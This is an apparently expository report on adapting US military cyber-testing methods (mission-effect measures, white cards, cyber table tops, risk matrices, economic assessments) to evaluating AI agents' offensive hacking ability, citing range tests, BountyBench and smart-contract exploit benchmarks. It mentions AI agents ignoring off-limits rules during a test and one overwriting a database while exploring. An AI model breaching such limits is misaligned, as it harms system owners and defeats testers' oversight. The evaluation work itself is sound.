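The squadron's commander already knows how much on-time departures matter, so the result needs little explanation. Using an existing parameter also stops anyone from choosing a measure afterwards to make the system look good or the attack look frightening. The choice of measure would matter a lot at the wholesaler. When the last truck leaves at 5 p.m., 150 parcels, or 37.5% of the day's work, have not shipped because of the attack. If a late truck ran and the staff stayed to pack the rest, a count at midnight would show no loss.

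Direct measurement is also uncertain. If the attack on the squadron had made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least as large as 18 to 12, in either direction, about 6% of the time. A single adversarial assessment may include far fewer than 20 flights. Testers also need to know how the system normally performs, which is harder to establish for a new system than for a warehouse that has shipped parcels for years.

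Sometimes nobody can measure the effect safely. No captain will let testers disable a ship's steering in a busy channel. DOT&E then allows validated simulations, closed environments and cyber ranges, if it has approved them, or another method that relies on experts. The experts should be independent, and they rate the effect as minor, major or severe. (The cyber table top, a planning exercise, has a finer scale with five levels.)

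An expert rating supports weaker conclusions than a count of late flights. DOT&E's list attaches no numbers to the three words, so one expert may call the loss of half the flights "severe" while another reserves the word for losing all of them. Averaging such ratings makes no sense, and comparing them across systems is risky. But experts can consider losses that no responsible tester would cause on purpose, and a rough estimate of those losses is better than leaving them out.

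A simulation can show fairly well what a false message does to software, but the people using the software may not behave as they would at sea. OPTEVFOR warns that laboratories and ranges make it very hard to get authentic human responses, and that testers who rely on them may be unable to judge how well a crew could limit the damage and recover. It requires the test plan to disclose any use of a laboratory or range in place of real operations as a limitation. This is a problem for AI evaluators, because almost all testing of attacking models takes place on ranges.

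### When the response does the damage

The defenders' response can also cause a mission effect. Suppose the agent at the wholesaler captures only the flag on the clerk's computer but sets off an alarm, and the administrator disconnects the order server for three hours to check it. Dispatch loses as much time as it did when the agent captured seven flags and overwrote the database.

DOT&E's record includes the nature of each response, such as containment or quarantine, who started it, and how long it took. A reader can compare when the administrator disconnected the server with when packing stopped. The 2014 list doesn't explicitly require testers to divide the lost time between the attack and the response, but they would have most of the information needed to do so.

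Whether to count a nervous administrator's decision against an AI model depends on the purpose of the test. In a comparison of two models' skill, the decision is irrelevant, and counting it could make the clumsier model look more dangerous because it sets off more alarms. But if the test is meant to estimate how much harm attacks with the model would do to organizations like the wholesaler, the lost hours belong in the total. Leaving them out would understate the risk from cheap, easily detected attacks that rarely get far.

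An administrator who instead leaves the server connected to keep parcels moving may give the agent another hour to copy customer data.

### White cards

The people running an assessment sometimes introduce a simulated event, called a white card. DOT&E allows white cards when a system is too fragile, or too important to current operations, for the attackers to carry out a real attack. It also allows them when the attackers fail to get in but the testers still want to see how users and defenders would respond to a successful intrusion.

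In an invented example, the attackers reach the controls of a ship's cooling system but aren't allowed to operate them. Instead, the test director hands the engineer on duty a card saying that the cooling has failed, and the engineer takes real actions in response to the simulated failure. The test can measure how long the crew takes to switch to a backup, but it gives no evidence that the attackers could have stopped the cooling.

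The record therefore has to include white cards. DOT&E requires a description of each card and the time testers issued it, under both the "react" and "restore" headings. Without the time, a reader might count the crew's response from the wrong moment or blame the defenders for missing an intrusion that never took place. DOT&E also says to use white cards only when necessary, because each one replaces something testers could have learned from the test.

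Overlooking a white card can greatly inflate a risk estimate. Suppose testers use one to give the attackers administrator access to the order server, and the attackers then stop dispatch in eight attempts out of ten. If real intruders would gain that access in only one attempt out of twenty, their chance of stopping dispatch is 0.05 × 0.8, or 4%. Someone who didn't know about the white card would take it to be 80%.

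The foothold that AISI gives agents on The Last Ones has the same effect. A completion rate on that range is the chance of taking over the network after getting inside. Calculating the overall probability of takeover also requires an estimate of how often attackers get inside. Testers can reasonably grant the first step, particularly when time is short and they want to study the later steps, as long as they report that condition with the result.

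### What the Navy calls a deficiency

OPTEVFOR defines a cyber survivability deficiency as a weakness or chain of weaknesses that would let an adversary achieve mission impacts from a specific foothold. In most Navy testing, a deficiency is a single problem that harms the mission, such as a pump that overheats. The cyber definition includes chains because an attacker usually has to combine several weaknesses.

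For example, a ship's maintenance laptop might still have its factory password and be able to reach a server that runs outdated software and feeds positions to the navigation display. A scan would list the password and the outdated software as separate vulnerabilities, and a flag count might give a point for each machine. Under the Navy's definition, they form one deficiency because an attacker could use the laptop to send the crew false positions. If neither machine gave access to anything important to the ship's mission, there would be no deficiency, even if a flag count still gave points for both.

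The finding includes the attacker's foothold because the same attack chain may be easy for a technician on board and impossible for someone on the internet. OPTEVFOR plans attacks from the position of an insider, an outsider or a "nearsider", roughly someone with partial trust or access. Including the foothold makes the definition a useful model for AI results. "The agent can stop dispatch from a clerk's computer" gives the starting point and the consequence, which are both missing from "the agent solved 7 of 10 tasks".

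After the test, the Navy's cyber specialists describe the technical chain, and the warfare division, whose staff know the mission, adds how the chain relates to the mission and how severe it is. AI evaluators mostly have people for the technical description. To imitate the Navy, they would have to bring in someone who understands how a broken database affects the day's work, such as a warehouse manager or a ship's officer.

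The Navy rates the severity of a deficiency by weighing the mission impact seen in the test against what an enemy would need to cause it. OPTEVFOR lists five factors and allows for others. The last column below is an inference about AI models, not part of the Navy's method.

| Factor | What the Navy asks | How a capable AI model might change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Physical access | Which layers of physical security would an attacker have to get through to achieve the same effect? | Very little, if someone still has to plug in a device |
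| Credentials | Does the attacker need special credentials? Are default passwords public, or is the password easy to guess? | Somewhat, since a model can look up default passwords and guess weak ones |
| Knowledge | Does the attack need specialized knowledge of the target or only general computer knowledge? | A lot for widely documented products, less for secret ones |
| Technical complexity | Does the attack need custom development, or does public code work? | A lot, if the model can write a working exploit itself |
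| White-carded assumptions | Which abilities did the testers grant the attackers? | It might let real attackers win access that the testers had to grant |

GPT-5.5 has written its own exploit on one range. If such a model makes custom exploits easy to develop, a deficiency that the Navy once rated as hard to exploit could become more severe without any change to the ship. An adversarial assessment therefore goes out of date as the system gets new software and equipment and as attackers get better tools. The Navy considers both when it decides whether to test again.

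The factors help testers think about likelihood but don't produce a probability. OPTEVFOR gives them no weights, and two boards could reasonably rate the same chain differently. The finding is stronger as a description of what the team did and saw than as a ranking of deficiencies.

### Why the observed effect may be too small

A written deficiency often describes a worse outcome than anyone saw in the test. OPTEVFOR says its team won't do destructive testing. The team also carries out only some of the possible attack chains, following planned sequences that the Navy calls attacker storyboards. These storyboards are meant to produce data on how the crew limits the damage and recovers, which may require only a moderate disruption.

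Suppose an attack could permanently disable the controller of a ship's cooling pump. The test team might instead switch the pump off for ten minutes and watch how the crew responds. The observed mission effect is ten minutes without cooling, but the deficiency sheet could fairly describe a loss lasting until a new controller arrives, which might take weeks. The report should include both and explain how the testers got from one to the other, because readers who see only the observed effect will underestimate the danger, and those who see only the sheet may think the testers demonstrated more than they did.

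A program office or the ship's owner can declare a component off-limits if testing might disrupt real operations, hurt someone, cause permanent damage or harm the surroundings. The attackers are then not allowed even to scan it. A lack of spare parts is not an acceptable reason by itself. The program must propose another way to evaluate the off-limits component, and the test plan must state the limitation if the missing data would affect the conclusion.

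These rules work only if attackers follow them, and AISI has already had to stop a test because some agents did not. On a working ship, a written off-limits list would not be a strong enough safeguard against an AI agent, so the testers would have to block its connection to anything it must not touch.

The observed effect can also be larger than a real outsider would cause. Before the adversarial phase, the Navy's team has full access to the system and help from its engineers, and DOT&E lets attackers use what they learned in the cooperative phase when they lack time for their own reconnaissance. A real outsider would have to discover the same things alone, without setting off an alarm. The severity factors partly correct for this help, but the recorded hours of lost work are not adjusted for it.

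### From the 2014 procedures to the 2025 guidebook

The Pentagon's cyber testers followed a six-step process until August 2014, when DOT&E replaced it with the two phases. For a test to be adequate, testers now had to find all significant vulnerabilities and record their effect on whether the unit accomplished its mission. DOT&E's *Cybersecurity OT&E Guidance* (2018) kept both phases and described mission effects as the loss of critical operational capability.

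The change spread beyond the testing of new equipment. DOT&E's *2019 Cyber Assessments* observed that the Department of Defense was widening its focus from defending networks to completing missions under attack. The department's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024) canceled the 2018 procedures and put cyberattacks into the same testing policy as physical, electromagnetic, chemical and nuclear threats. It also mentions AI-based threats among those that testers may have to represent.

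The 2025 guidebook replaced and expanded the 2018 procedures, but DOT&E meant it to be temporary. According to OPTEVFOR, it applies until joint guidance for developmental and operational testing comes out. Developmental testing helps engineers find and fix problems while they build a system, and operational testing has the intended users operate it. Plans to align the two go back to at least June 2023, when slides from CSIAC (2023), a Defense Department information center, showed them together in a future process.

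No joint guidance appears to have replaced the guidebook so far. The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), in force since February, covers only developmental testing and leaves the requirement for operational testing in place. It does tie developmental tests more closely to the mission by requiring testers to check whether a system recovers critical functions within the time the mission allows. More changes are likely, because DOT&E promises in its *2025 Annual Report* to reexamine and overhaul its test policy, guidance and manuals.

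### Testing the military's own cyber weapons

The closest defense precedent for judging the attacker instead of the target is DOT&E's work on offensive cyber tools, which US forces use to disrupt or destroy an enemy's data systems.

The work began on a small scale. The defense news site C4ISRNET reported more than 10 offensive cyber events in fiscal 2018 and more than a dozen in fiscal 2019 (*Pentagon weapons tester hones in on cyber tools*, 2020), then seven in fiscal 2020 (*Pentagon's weapon tester pushes for better assessments of offensive cyber tools*, 2021). The tools ranged from tactical devices against terrorists to advanced attacks meant for nation-states. Some of the events were only demonstrations or planning, so the totals are a poor guide to how thoroughly any particular tool was tested. DOT&E's *2020 Cyber Assessments* also mentions analyses of mission effects from that year,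 and warns that AI-based technologies would soon need entirely new assessment methods.

DOT&E found that realistic tests were neither routine nor rigorous enough to give commanders confidence that the tools would work as designed. C4ISRNET notes that a commander who plans to use a missile knows its approximate blast radius and can try to limit unintended damage. Testers of cyber weapons needed more expert help, better intelligence about targets and their defenses, and teams able to portray a near-equal adversary. They also lacked test ranges for attacks that travel by radio. DOT&E has separately criticized the Pentagon for fielding offensive cyber capabilities without operationally realistic threat testing.

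The results of such tests also go out of date quickly. An attack that depends on one software flaw stops working when the target's owner fixes it. General Paul Nakasone, who then led US Cyber Command, said in 2019 that its capabilities rarely lasted six months, while a guided bomb might be useful for ten years. An AI agent, however, can look for another flaw when the first is fixed. A test of an agent should therefore cover several versions of the target with different weaknesses. Otherwise the results may mostly reflect how long one flaw went unfixed rather than what the agent can do.

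A 2024 Department of Defense manual sets a standard for what weapon tests should measure, under the name "lethality testing". For offensive cyber capabilities, this includes the required effects on the adversary's system and on the mission that system supports. The Department of War's July 2026 instruction on cyber weapons has no such requirement of its own, but it directs testers to follow the 2024 manual. The public record doesn't show how often testers have measured effects on the adversary's mission.

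Lethality testing also covers the number of weapons needed to achieve the desired effect against a realistic target. AI evaluators could easily adapt this measure by counting the attempts needed to achieve a mission effect. If an agent stops the wholesaler's dispatch for at least an hour in one attempt out of four, an attacker needs an average of four attempts per stoppage. At $85 per attempt, each stoppage costs an average of $340 in computing. This is Irregular's cost per success, with a mission effect in place of a captured flag. Evaluators could use it to compare models on the same network with the same defenders.

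The comparison is limited because a weapon tester checks whether a tool delivers the effect a commander wants, while an AI agent may cause harm that nobody intended. The agent did this when it overwrote the wholesaler's database while exploring. Testers would have to record such side effects as carefully as the intended ones. The 2024 manual also sets a precedent for this by including collateral damage in its testing policy.

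The 2026 instruction adds that, before using a weapon, commanders should have a "measurable degree of confidence" that it works as designed and will provide the mission capabilities they need. In an emergency, they may waive some test considerations but not all, and they must report any weapons they used under a waiver. The Department of War also expects commanders to work with the evaluators on combat assessment, the study of what an attack achieved. This lets the evaluators compare predicted and actual effects. To check their own predictions in the same way, AI evaluators would need detailed reports of real intrusions, including which model the attackers used and how much work the victim lost.

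## The cyber table top and its five-level scale of mission impact

The Pentagon also estimates mission effects before anyone attacks a system, using a structured process called a mission-based cyber risk assessment. The assessment covers which cyberattacks could stop a unit from doing its job, how much damage each would do, and how likely each is to work. *Operational Resilience in Cyberspace*, from the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, lists these assessments as one of six activities that testers repeat while planning a system's cyber tests.

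A cyber table top is a discussion exercise and one method of mission-based assessment. The people who use a system plan a mission on it, and a team acting as attackers explains how they would stop the mission. The Department of War's *Cyber Table Top Guide* (2026) gives the current instructions, updating a method the Pentagon first published in 2018. Because the exercise involves no actual attacks, it costs less than other methods and works even for a system that hasn't been built.

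AI evaluators could use the cyber table top's scale to rate an intrusion's mission impact without attacking a working organization. But the exercise doesn't measure an attacker's skill, because experts estimate each attack's chance of success and nobody tries the attacks until later live tests.

### Three teams and four steps

A control team organizes the exercise and is responsible for the results. It includes at least its own leader, a facilitator, the leaders of the other two teams and several notetakers. The operational team carries out the mission on paper. It consists of the system's intended users, defenders and maintainers, and engineers who can explain the design. The opposing team needs only four to eight people, such as penetration testers and specialists in offensive cyber operations. The Department of War considers the leader of this team the most important role, and that person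 must have taken part in earlier table tops.

One person can fill several roles, but some people are indispensable. For example, the analysts should not meet without the leaders of the control and operational teams. The exercise also has to be held in person, because the department has found that it doesn't work well by video.

| Step | What happens | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The control team recruits participants, collects technical documents, approves both sides' missions and drafts the scoring rules | 30–60 days |
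| Exercise | The opposing team presents its attacks, and all the participants discuss what would happen | 3–5 days |
| Analysis | A smaller group scores the attacks in about three meetings of up to three days each, with homework in between | 30–60 days |
| Reporting | The control team presents a technical briefing for engineers and testers and a shorter one for leaders | Varies |

The first three steps therefore take between 63 and 125 days, although a small system may need only a one-day version of the exercise. A full table top would be too slow for a release like Kimi K3's. But impact ratings describe the target and its mission, so evaluators could prepare them before a new model is released and reuse them for later models.

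In the exercise, each attack takes up to 20 minutes to present and debate, so six hours of discussion cover about 18 attacks. The department wants a representative set of attacks, not a complete list. The attackers describe what they would do to the system, and the operators explain what they would notice, how they could work around the problem and how long recovery would take. The operators are also supposed to point out opportunities the attackers have missed. Attacks have to be plausible given the system's documents, but nobody has to prove they work.

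Afterward, the analysts enter each attack as a row in a spreadsheet. They usually put methods of gaining access, moving between machines and controlling malware remotely on one sheet. Attacks with an effect, such as blocking communications, altering messages, or destroying or stealing data, go on a second sheet. Every attack gets a likelihood score, but only those on the second sheet get an impact score, because the department says access methods "do not have mission impact." Most of the 32 steps on AISI's range The Last Ones would go on the first sheet.

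### The impact scale

The Department of War gives an example impact scale, which each team is meant to adapt to its own system. It has three columns of criteria.

| Level | Mission capability | Delay to the mission | System performance | Data lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full | Under 5 minutes | Not affected | None |
| 2 | Partial to full | 5–30 minutes | Marginally affected | Publicly accessible data |
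| 3 | Partial | 30–60 minutes | Partial loss of functionality | Controlled unclassified information |
| 4 | None to partial | 1–2.5 hours | Major loss of functionality | Controlled unclassified information or new technology |
| 5 | None | More than 2.5 hours | Severe effect or total loss of functionality | Classified information |

Controlled unclassified information is material that the government restricts without classifying it as secret. Many maintenance manuals and technical drawings fall into this category.

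The delay column is the easiest to apply because it uses a quantity the operators already track. People could disagree about how to apply the other columns, just as they could with DOT&E's "minor", "major" and "severe".

An attack can also fit a different level in each column. Suppose an intruder copies one classified file without slowing anything down. The attack scores 1 for delay, 1 for performance and 5 for data. Each attack must receive a single impact number, but the guide gives no rule for combining the columns. Using the highest score would make the attack a 5, the same as a total loss of the mission, while averaging would give 2.3, which rounds to level 2.

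Taking the highest score is safer if the purpose is to avoid overlooking a serious attack. Averaging would let two harmless results offset a severe one, and it treats the levels as evenly spaced, even though level 2 spans 25 minutes of delay and level 4 spans an hour and a half. But taking the highest score puts very different losses in the same group. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) makes a similar criticism of an engineering method for studying product failures, which ranks annoyances and safety failures on the same ten-point scale. A team could avoid the problem by reporting all three scores.

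The data column also grades only the sensitivity of lost data, so false data has no obvious place on the scale. If an intruder altered a drone's video to hide a truck, the mission might run on time, with every system apparently working and no secret lost. The altered video could still do more damage than a three-hour delay, because commanders would trust it. The scale is only an example, so a team concerned about false data can add a column for it.

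### How attacks get a likelihood score

Likelihood also usually gets a score from 1 to 5. The department's example combines judgments of the attack's cost or effort and its chance of success. The leader of the opposing team proposes the scoring rules, and the control team approves them. After the exercise, that leader scores each attack and explains the reasoning in writing. A word like "easy" is not enough, because a tester has to understand why the attack should work. The analysts can then raise or lower the score, for example if the operators described a safeguard that the attackers didn't know about.

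The score usually excludes the chance that an enemy would attempt the attack. Analysts may also assume that the attacker is already inside the network. They can adjust the score for the difficulty of getting in, but this is optional, so two teams could give the same attack very different scores if only one makes the adjustment.

NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30) scores the chance that someone attempts an attack separately from the chance that the attempt does harm. Each score runs from 0 to 100 and falls into one of five bands: very low (0–4), low (5–20), moderate (21–79), high (80–95) and very high (96–100). A lookup table then combines the two bands into an overall likelihood.

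Suppose an enemy has a 10% chance of attempting an attack, and an attempt has a 90% chance of doing harm. In a table top that ignores the chance of an attempt, analysts would rate the likelihood high. NIST's lookup table combines "low" and "high" into "moderate". Multiplying the percentages gives 9%, which falls in the low band. The same estimates produce three different ratings, so a reader needs to know which method the analysts used. NIST warns that its likelihoods are scores based on evidence and expert judgment, not probabilities in the statistical sense.

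The likelihood and impact scores then place each attack on a risk matrix, a five-by-five grid based on one in NIST's guide. Likelihood increases from bottom to top and impact from left to right, and each cell represents an overall level of risk. Leaders see how many attacks fall in each cell, along with recommendations to test the system, fix a weakness, accept a risk or study it further.

### Two intrusions on a drone mission

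The Department of War illustrates the method with a 24-hour surveillance mission. A unit has to watch a terrorist training camp with drones because an important target may visit. The drones take turns over the camp, six hours at a time, and send live video to a ground station and to portable terminals. The opposing team's mission is to keep the unit from getting useful video of the visitor.

In a hypothetical addition to the department's example, testers add ten flags to this unit's machines and run two intrusions. Intrusion A captures eight flags, on office computers and maintenance laptops that hold no mission data. One computer has to restart, which delays the mission by four minutes. Intrusion B captures two flags, one on a maintenance laptop and one on the ground station. It then disables the ground station for three hours, and the unit has no other way to receive the video.

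| | Intrusion A | Intrusion B |
|---|---|---|
| Flags captured | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Delay | 4 minutes (level 1) | 3 hours (level 5) |
| System performance | Not affected (level 1) | Total loss at the ground station (level 5) |
| Data lost | None (level 1) | None (level 1) |
| Impact if the highest level counts | 1 | 5 |

Intrusion A looks four times as successful as B when measured by flags, but B is at the top of the mission impact scale and A is at the bottom. B ranks above A however the analysts combine the columns, since averaging them would still give B a 3.7. The unit loses an eighth of its surveillance time to B and about 0.3% to A.

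As at the wholesaler, the two scores measure different things, and neither is enough on its own to determine which intrusion is the greater risk. If A works nearly every time and B works once in a hundred attempts, the expected delay per attempt is about 4 minutes for A and 1.8 minutes for B.

The operators could also change B's rating. In the department's scenario, a portable terminal can control a drone. If the unit could switch its surveillance to a terminal in ten minutes, the delay would fall to level 2, even with the ground station still out of action for three hours. The analysts would then have a 2 for delay and a 5 for performance, and the final rating would depend on the missing rule for combining them. The 2 is more informative about the mission, because the unit needs the video more than it needs any particular machine.

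Spare equipment matters just as much. Only two of the unit's four drones work, and repairing one that breaks down takes 18 hours. If malware from a maintenance laptop grounded one of the working drones, the other might cover the camp only half the time, because after each six-hour watch it needs about an hour to fly out and back and up to five hours of maintenance. The gaps of up to six hours would rate a 5. If all four drones worked, a replacement could arrive in about half an hour, and that gap would fall on the border between levels 2 and 3.

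A delay rating can be correct and still not reflect the harm to the mission's purpose. If Intrusion A has the video down during the three minutes the visitor spends in the open, the unit has lost what it came for, but the delay is still rated level 1. The opposing team therefore has to say when in the mission each attack would happen, and the operators should rate the timing as well as the length of the delay.

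### When the matrix gets the order wrong

Intrusions A and B are easy to rank because they fall at opposite ends of the impact scale. Attacks that are closer together on the scale are harder to rank. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. One reason is range compression, in which a matrix gives the same rating to risks of very different sizes. On the table top's scale, a three-hour delay and the loss of the whole 24-hour mission both rate a 5.

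A matrix can also give the smaller of two risks the higher rating. Compare two attacks on the drone mission, treating NIST's likelihood scores as percentages:

| | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 75% | 25% |
| NIST likelihood band | Moderate (21–79) | Moderate (21–79) |
| Delay if it succeeds | 58 minutes | 65 minutes |
| Impact level | 3 | 4 |
| Expected delay | 0.75 × 58 = 43.5 minutes | 0.25 × 65 = 16.25 minutes |

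The expected delay from the first attack is 2.7 times as long as that from the second. But both attacks are in the same row of the matrix, and the second is one column further right, where impact is higher. In any sensible matrix, risk never falls as impact rises, so the first attack can't rate higher than the second, and it will rate lower if the two cells have different risk levels.

The moderate band causes much of this problem because it covers more than half of the 0–100 scale. A table top team can set its own likelihood levels, and narrower bands would help. With five equal bands of 20 points, these two attacks would fall in different rows, and the matrix could rank them correctly. But it would still misrank other pairs. A 59% chance of a 58-minute delay and a 41% chance of a 65-minute delay would share a row, although the expected delays are 34.2 and 26.7 minutes. This error is smaller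 than the earlier one, but no set of bands removes the problem entirely.

Krisper repeats an example from Cox's work in which a real matrix reverses the order of two risks. The matrix comes from a US military safety standard that used words such as "frequent" and "negligible" to grade hazards. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both count as frequent. The first leak rates as medium because each spill is negligible, while the second rates as high. But the first loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

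Such mistakes are most common when the more likely events are also less harmful. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's argument, notes that this pattern is quite common and that ranking events at random can then work better than using the matrix. Cyberattacks may well follow the pattern, because attacks on ordinary office machines are often easier than attacks on the equipment a mission depends on. But nobody has shown that it holds for the attacks in table tops, so Cox's worst case is a reason for caution but can't be used to estimate how often these exercises go wrong.

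Wide bands are an even bigger problem for judging AI models. Suppose a new model raises an attacker's chance of success from 25% to 75%. The expected delay triples, but the attack stays in the same cell. A later model that raised the chance from 79% to 80% would move the attack up a row.

Julian Talbot (2018), who writes about risk management, argues that risk matrices can be very effective for getting quick results in a workshop and for presenting data, but concedes that biased or inexperienced users can produce misleading ratings. In a reply to Cox, he also objects that the 2008 paper used a poor table of consequences and lacked proper descriptions of likelihood. Better descriptions reduce disagreement about which level applies, but they don't fix the comparison above, in which both the delays and the chances are exact numbers.

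The defense is stronger for the Pentagon's intended use. A table top team mainly needs to decide which attacks to test or fix first, and a matrix can separate a level 1 from a level 5 well enough for that. Cox recommends keeping matrices but using them with caution and explaining the judgments behind them. Krisper wants to replace them with probability models, but Krisper's research group is developing a tool based on such models. A simpler improvement is to write the estimated minutes and percentages next to each rating. The table top's spreadsheet already has room for explanations, and a reader who sees "75%, 58 minutes" can calculate the expected delay.

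### Whether raters agree

All of these calculations depend on the experts putting each attack in the right row and column. The Department of War states that agreeing on the criteria in advance "ensures a consistent and repeatable assessment of mission impact". Agreed criteria are a reason to expect consistent ratings, but the department's guide contains no data on how often two groups give the same attack the same rating.

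The reason is fairly good for the delay column. Two people who both expect a 45-minute delay have to choose level 3, whatever they think of the word "partial". But people still have to predict the delay, and shared criteria don't make their predictions agree. A pilot who has used the portable terminals may expect ten minutes, while an engineer who has only read the manual expects two hours.

Raters can disagree about the level even when they agree on the prediction. Suppose everyone accepts that an attack has a 90% chance of causing a 4-minute delay and a 10% chance of causing a 3-hour one. A rater who goes by the most likely result will choose level 1, one who goes by the average delay (0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 180 = 21.6 minutes) will choose level 2, and one who goes by the worst case will choose level 5. This illustrates Cox's argument that nobody can categorize severity objectively when the consequences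 are uncertain, and that different users may give opposite ratings to the same risk. The analysts can avoid the problem by entering the short and long delays as separate variants of the attack, each with its own likelihood.

Research on verbal ratings also gives reason for doubt. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) cites work by Budescu and colleagues, who found that people can understand the same descriptions very differently even after reading specific guidance. This evidence is indirect because it doesn't come from operators rating cyberattacks on their own systems. It also applies more to phrases such as "marginally affected" than to a threshold of 30 minutes.

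Another fault is centering bias, the tendency to avoid the ends of a scale. JPT, a petroleum industry magazine, lists it among the known problems of risk matrices in an article on a review of 30 papers from that industry. In a table top, this bias could turn some 5s into 4s and some 1s into 2s. Raters would then appear to agree more because they would be using fewer levels, but their ratings would contain less information.

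The criteria are also less fixed in advance than the department's claim suggests. The control team drafts them before the exercise and the operational team refines them before hearing the attacks, but nobody finalizes them until the analysis, when everyone knows which attacks are under discussion. If an embarrassing attack would cause a 65-minute delay, moving the boundary of level 4 from 60 to 70 minutes would lower its rating. The department warns that the longer a team waits to finalize the criteria, the more it risks inflating or deflating the scores to suit preconceived goals. The office responsible for the system must agree with the findings before the final briefings, which gives it a chance to correct errors but also to press for lower ratings.

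A table top can't show how much its raters disagree, because one group discusses each attack until it settles on a level. NIST defines reproducibility as the ability of different experts to get the same results from the same data. The control team could test this by having two groups of operators choose levels separately, using the same attack descriptions and criteria.

Some ratings would match by chance, so counting matches would not be enough. A common correction is Cohen's kappa, κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed share of matching ratings and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. If the groups matched on 12 of 20 attacks and chance would produce 5 matches, κ would be (0.60 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or about 0.47. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. A weighted version of kappa would suit the impact scale better,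 because a disagreement between levels 1 and 5 counts more heavily than one between 3 and 4.

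## Money lost as the measure of consequence

Raters can agree that $4,000 left a bank account even when they disagree about whether an attack caused a "partial" or a "major" loss of function. Money is also the only measure of consequence that both Pentagon testers and AI researchers already use, although they use it to count different things.

### The Pentagon's economic assessments

In January 2015, DOT&E told testers to add a financial examination to the cyber tests of any system that handles payments, purchasing or other transfers of funds. DOT&E's *Cyber Economic Vulnerability Assessments* (2015), a memo that is no longer in force, describes three stages: scenario writing, a tabletop exercise and an adversarial test. Alongside these stages, analysts search the system's records for fraud.

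Testers write the scenarios with financial auditors, using reports of real intrusions into companies. Each scenario has an attacker, a goal and the steps to reach it. It may also include a diversion that shifts blame to someone else, or pressure on the staff who run the process. The scenarios range from small frauds to attacks that could seriously damage the US government's finances. About three months before the live test, the attackers and defenders discuss and refine the scenarios.

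A certified team then attacks the real system while its defenders do their ordinary work. If the team can't break in, it continues as an insider, which limits the finding in the same way as a white card. The system's owners may also stop the team just before it causes any effect and have it demonstrate the rest on a separate copy. In DOT&E's example schedule, the first planning meeting is 180 days before the attack.

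The team needs someone who knows how to turn access into money. An administrator's password isn't enough to get a false invoice paid if payment also requires an approved supplier, a matching purchase order and a second person's signature. AI evaluators rarely need this kind of expert, because capturing a flag doesn't involve getting past an approval process.

DOT&E suggests that the search of past records cover two years of transactions. Software flags exceptions such as near-duplicate invoices, payments far above a supplier's usual amount, invoices dated before the order, and purchases split up to stay under a spending limit. Fraud experts then decide which exceptions are real. Any fraud they find happened before the test, so it shows that the system's controls failed but not what the test attackers could do.

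The memo gives no formula for turning confirmed fraud into a loss. A reasonable method is to add up the payments that went to the wrong party, subtract whatever the victim recovers, and add the cost of the response. DOT&E warns that one transaction can appear in several sets of exceptions, so adding the sets together can count a payment twice. Suppose the software flags a $40,000 payment at the medical wholesaler as both a near-duplicate and unusually large, and a $25,000 payment as unusually large. The totals for the two categories add up to $105,000, although only $65,000 left the account. If an auditor finds that the $25,000 paid for a genuine bulk order, and the bank recovers $15,000 of the fraudulent $40,000 payment, the wholesaler has lost $25,000 plus the cost of the investigation.

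### BountyBench: the price of a bug

Many companies pay outsiders a bounty for reporting a security flaw, and some also pay for a fix. In *BountyBench*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) used these payments to put a dollar value on what AI agents can do. They rebuilt 25 real software systems containing 40 flaws that had earned bounties from $10 to $30,485. In separate tasks, agents had to find each flaw without being told what it was, exploit it from a full description, and repair it.

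The researchers tested eight agents and gave each up to three attempts per task. Three were commercial coding agents: Claude Code, and OpenAI's Codex CLI with two models. The other five used a simpler program that the researchers built. All the models are now well out of date, but the results for finding flaws show how the scoring works.

| Agent | Flaws found, of 40 | Value in bounties | Running cost |
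|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI with o3-high | 5 | $3,720 | $123 |
| Codex CLI with o4-mini | 2 | $2,400 | $70 |
| Claude Code | 2 | $1,350 | $185 |
| Researchers' agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 | $1,025 | $203 |
| Researchers' agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | $1,080 | $66 |
| Researchers' agent with DeepSeek-R1 | 1 | $125 | $115 |

The remaining two agents found nothing. Three agents have the same 5% success rate, but the most valuable pair of finds among them is worth more than twice as much as the least valuable. With so few finds, an agent's total depends heavily on which flaws it happened to find.

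Fixing flaws brought in much more than finding them. Codex CLI with o4-mini fixed 90% of the flaws, worth $14,422, for $21 in running costs. Across all eight agents, Zhang and colleagues report $69,508 for repairs and $9,700 for finds. These totals count a bounty once for every agent that earned it, but a company pays it only once. Counting each bounty once, the researchers get $14,793.50 for repairs and $5,825 for finds.

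The best agent at exploiting flaws exploited 27 of the 40, but the benchmark assigns no dollar value to those successes. Bounty programs don't pay separately for an exploit, and the researchers acknowledge that the harm from an attack is harder to quantify. The paper's subtitle refers to the "dollar impact" of attackers as well as defenders, but the dollar figures come only from work that helps the defender.

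### Smart contracts: the amount an agent could take

In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project with Anthropic, valued attacks on smart contracts by how much money a thief would gain. Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer cryptocurrency without a person approving each transaction. A flaw in one can let a thief take money directly. Researchers can measure the thief's gain by copying the blockchain as it stood on a given day and running the attack on the copy.

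SCONE-bench has 405 smart contracts that thieves exploited between 2020 and 2025. An agent had 60 minutes to find a flaw and write a working attack, and the researchers counted the best of eight attempts. Ten models together succeeded on 207 contracts and took $550.1 million in simulated funds. The models might have read about many of those thefts during training, so the researchers also reported results separately for thefts after the models' training data ended. On these, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together succeeded on 19 of 34 contracts, for up to $4.6 million.

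Xiao and colleagues prefer dollars to success rates because attackers care about how much they can take, and because two successful attacks can take very different amounts. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 both succeeded against one contract and so count equally in a success rate, but GPT-5 took $1.12 million, while Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million by going after every pool of money with the same flaw.

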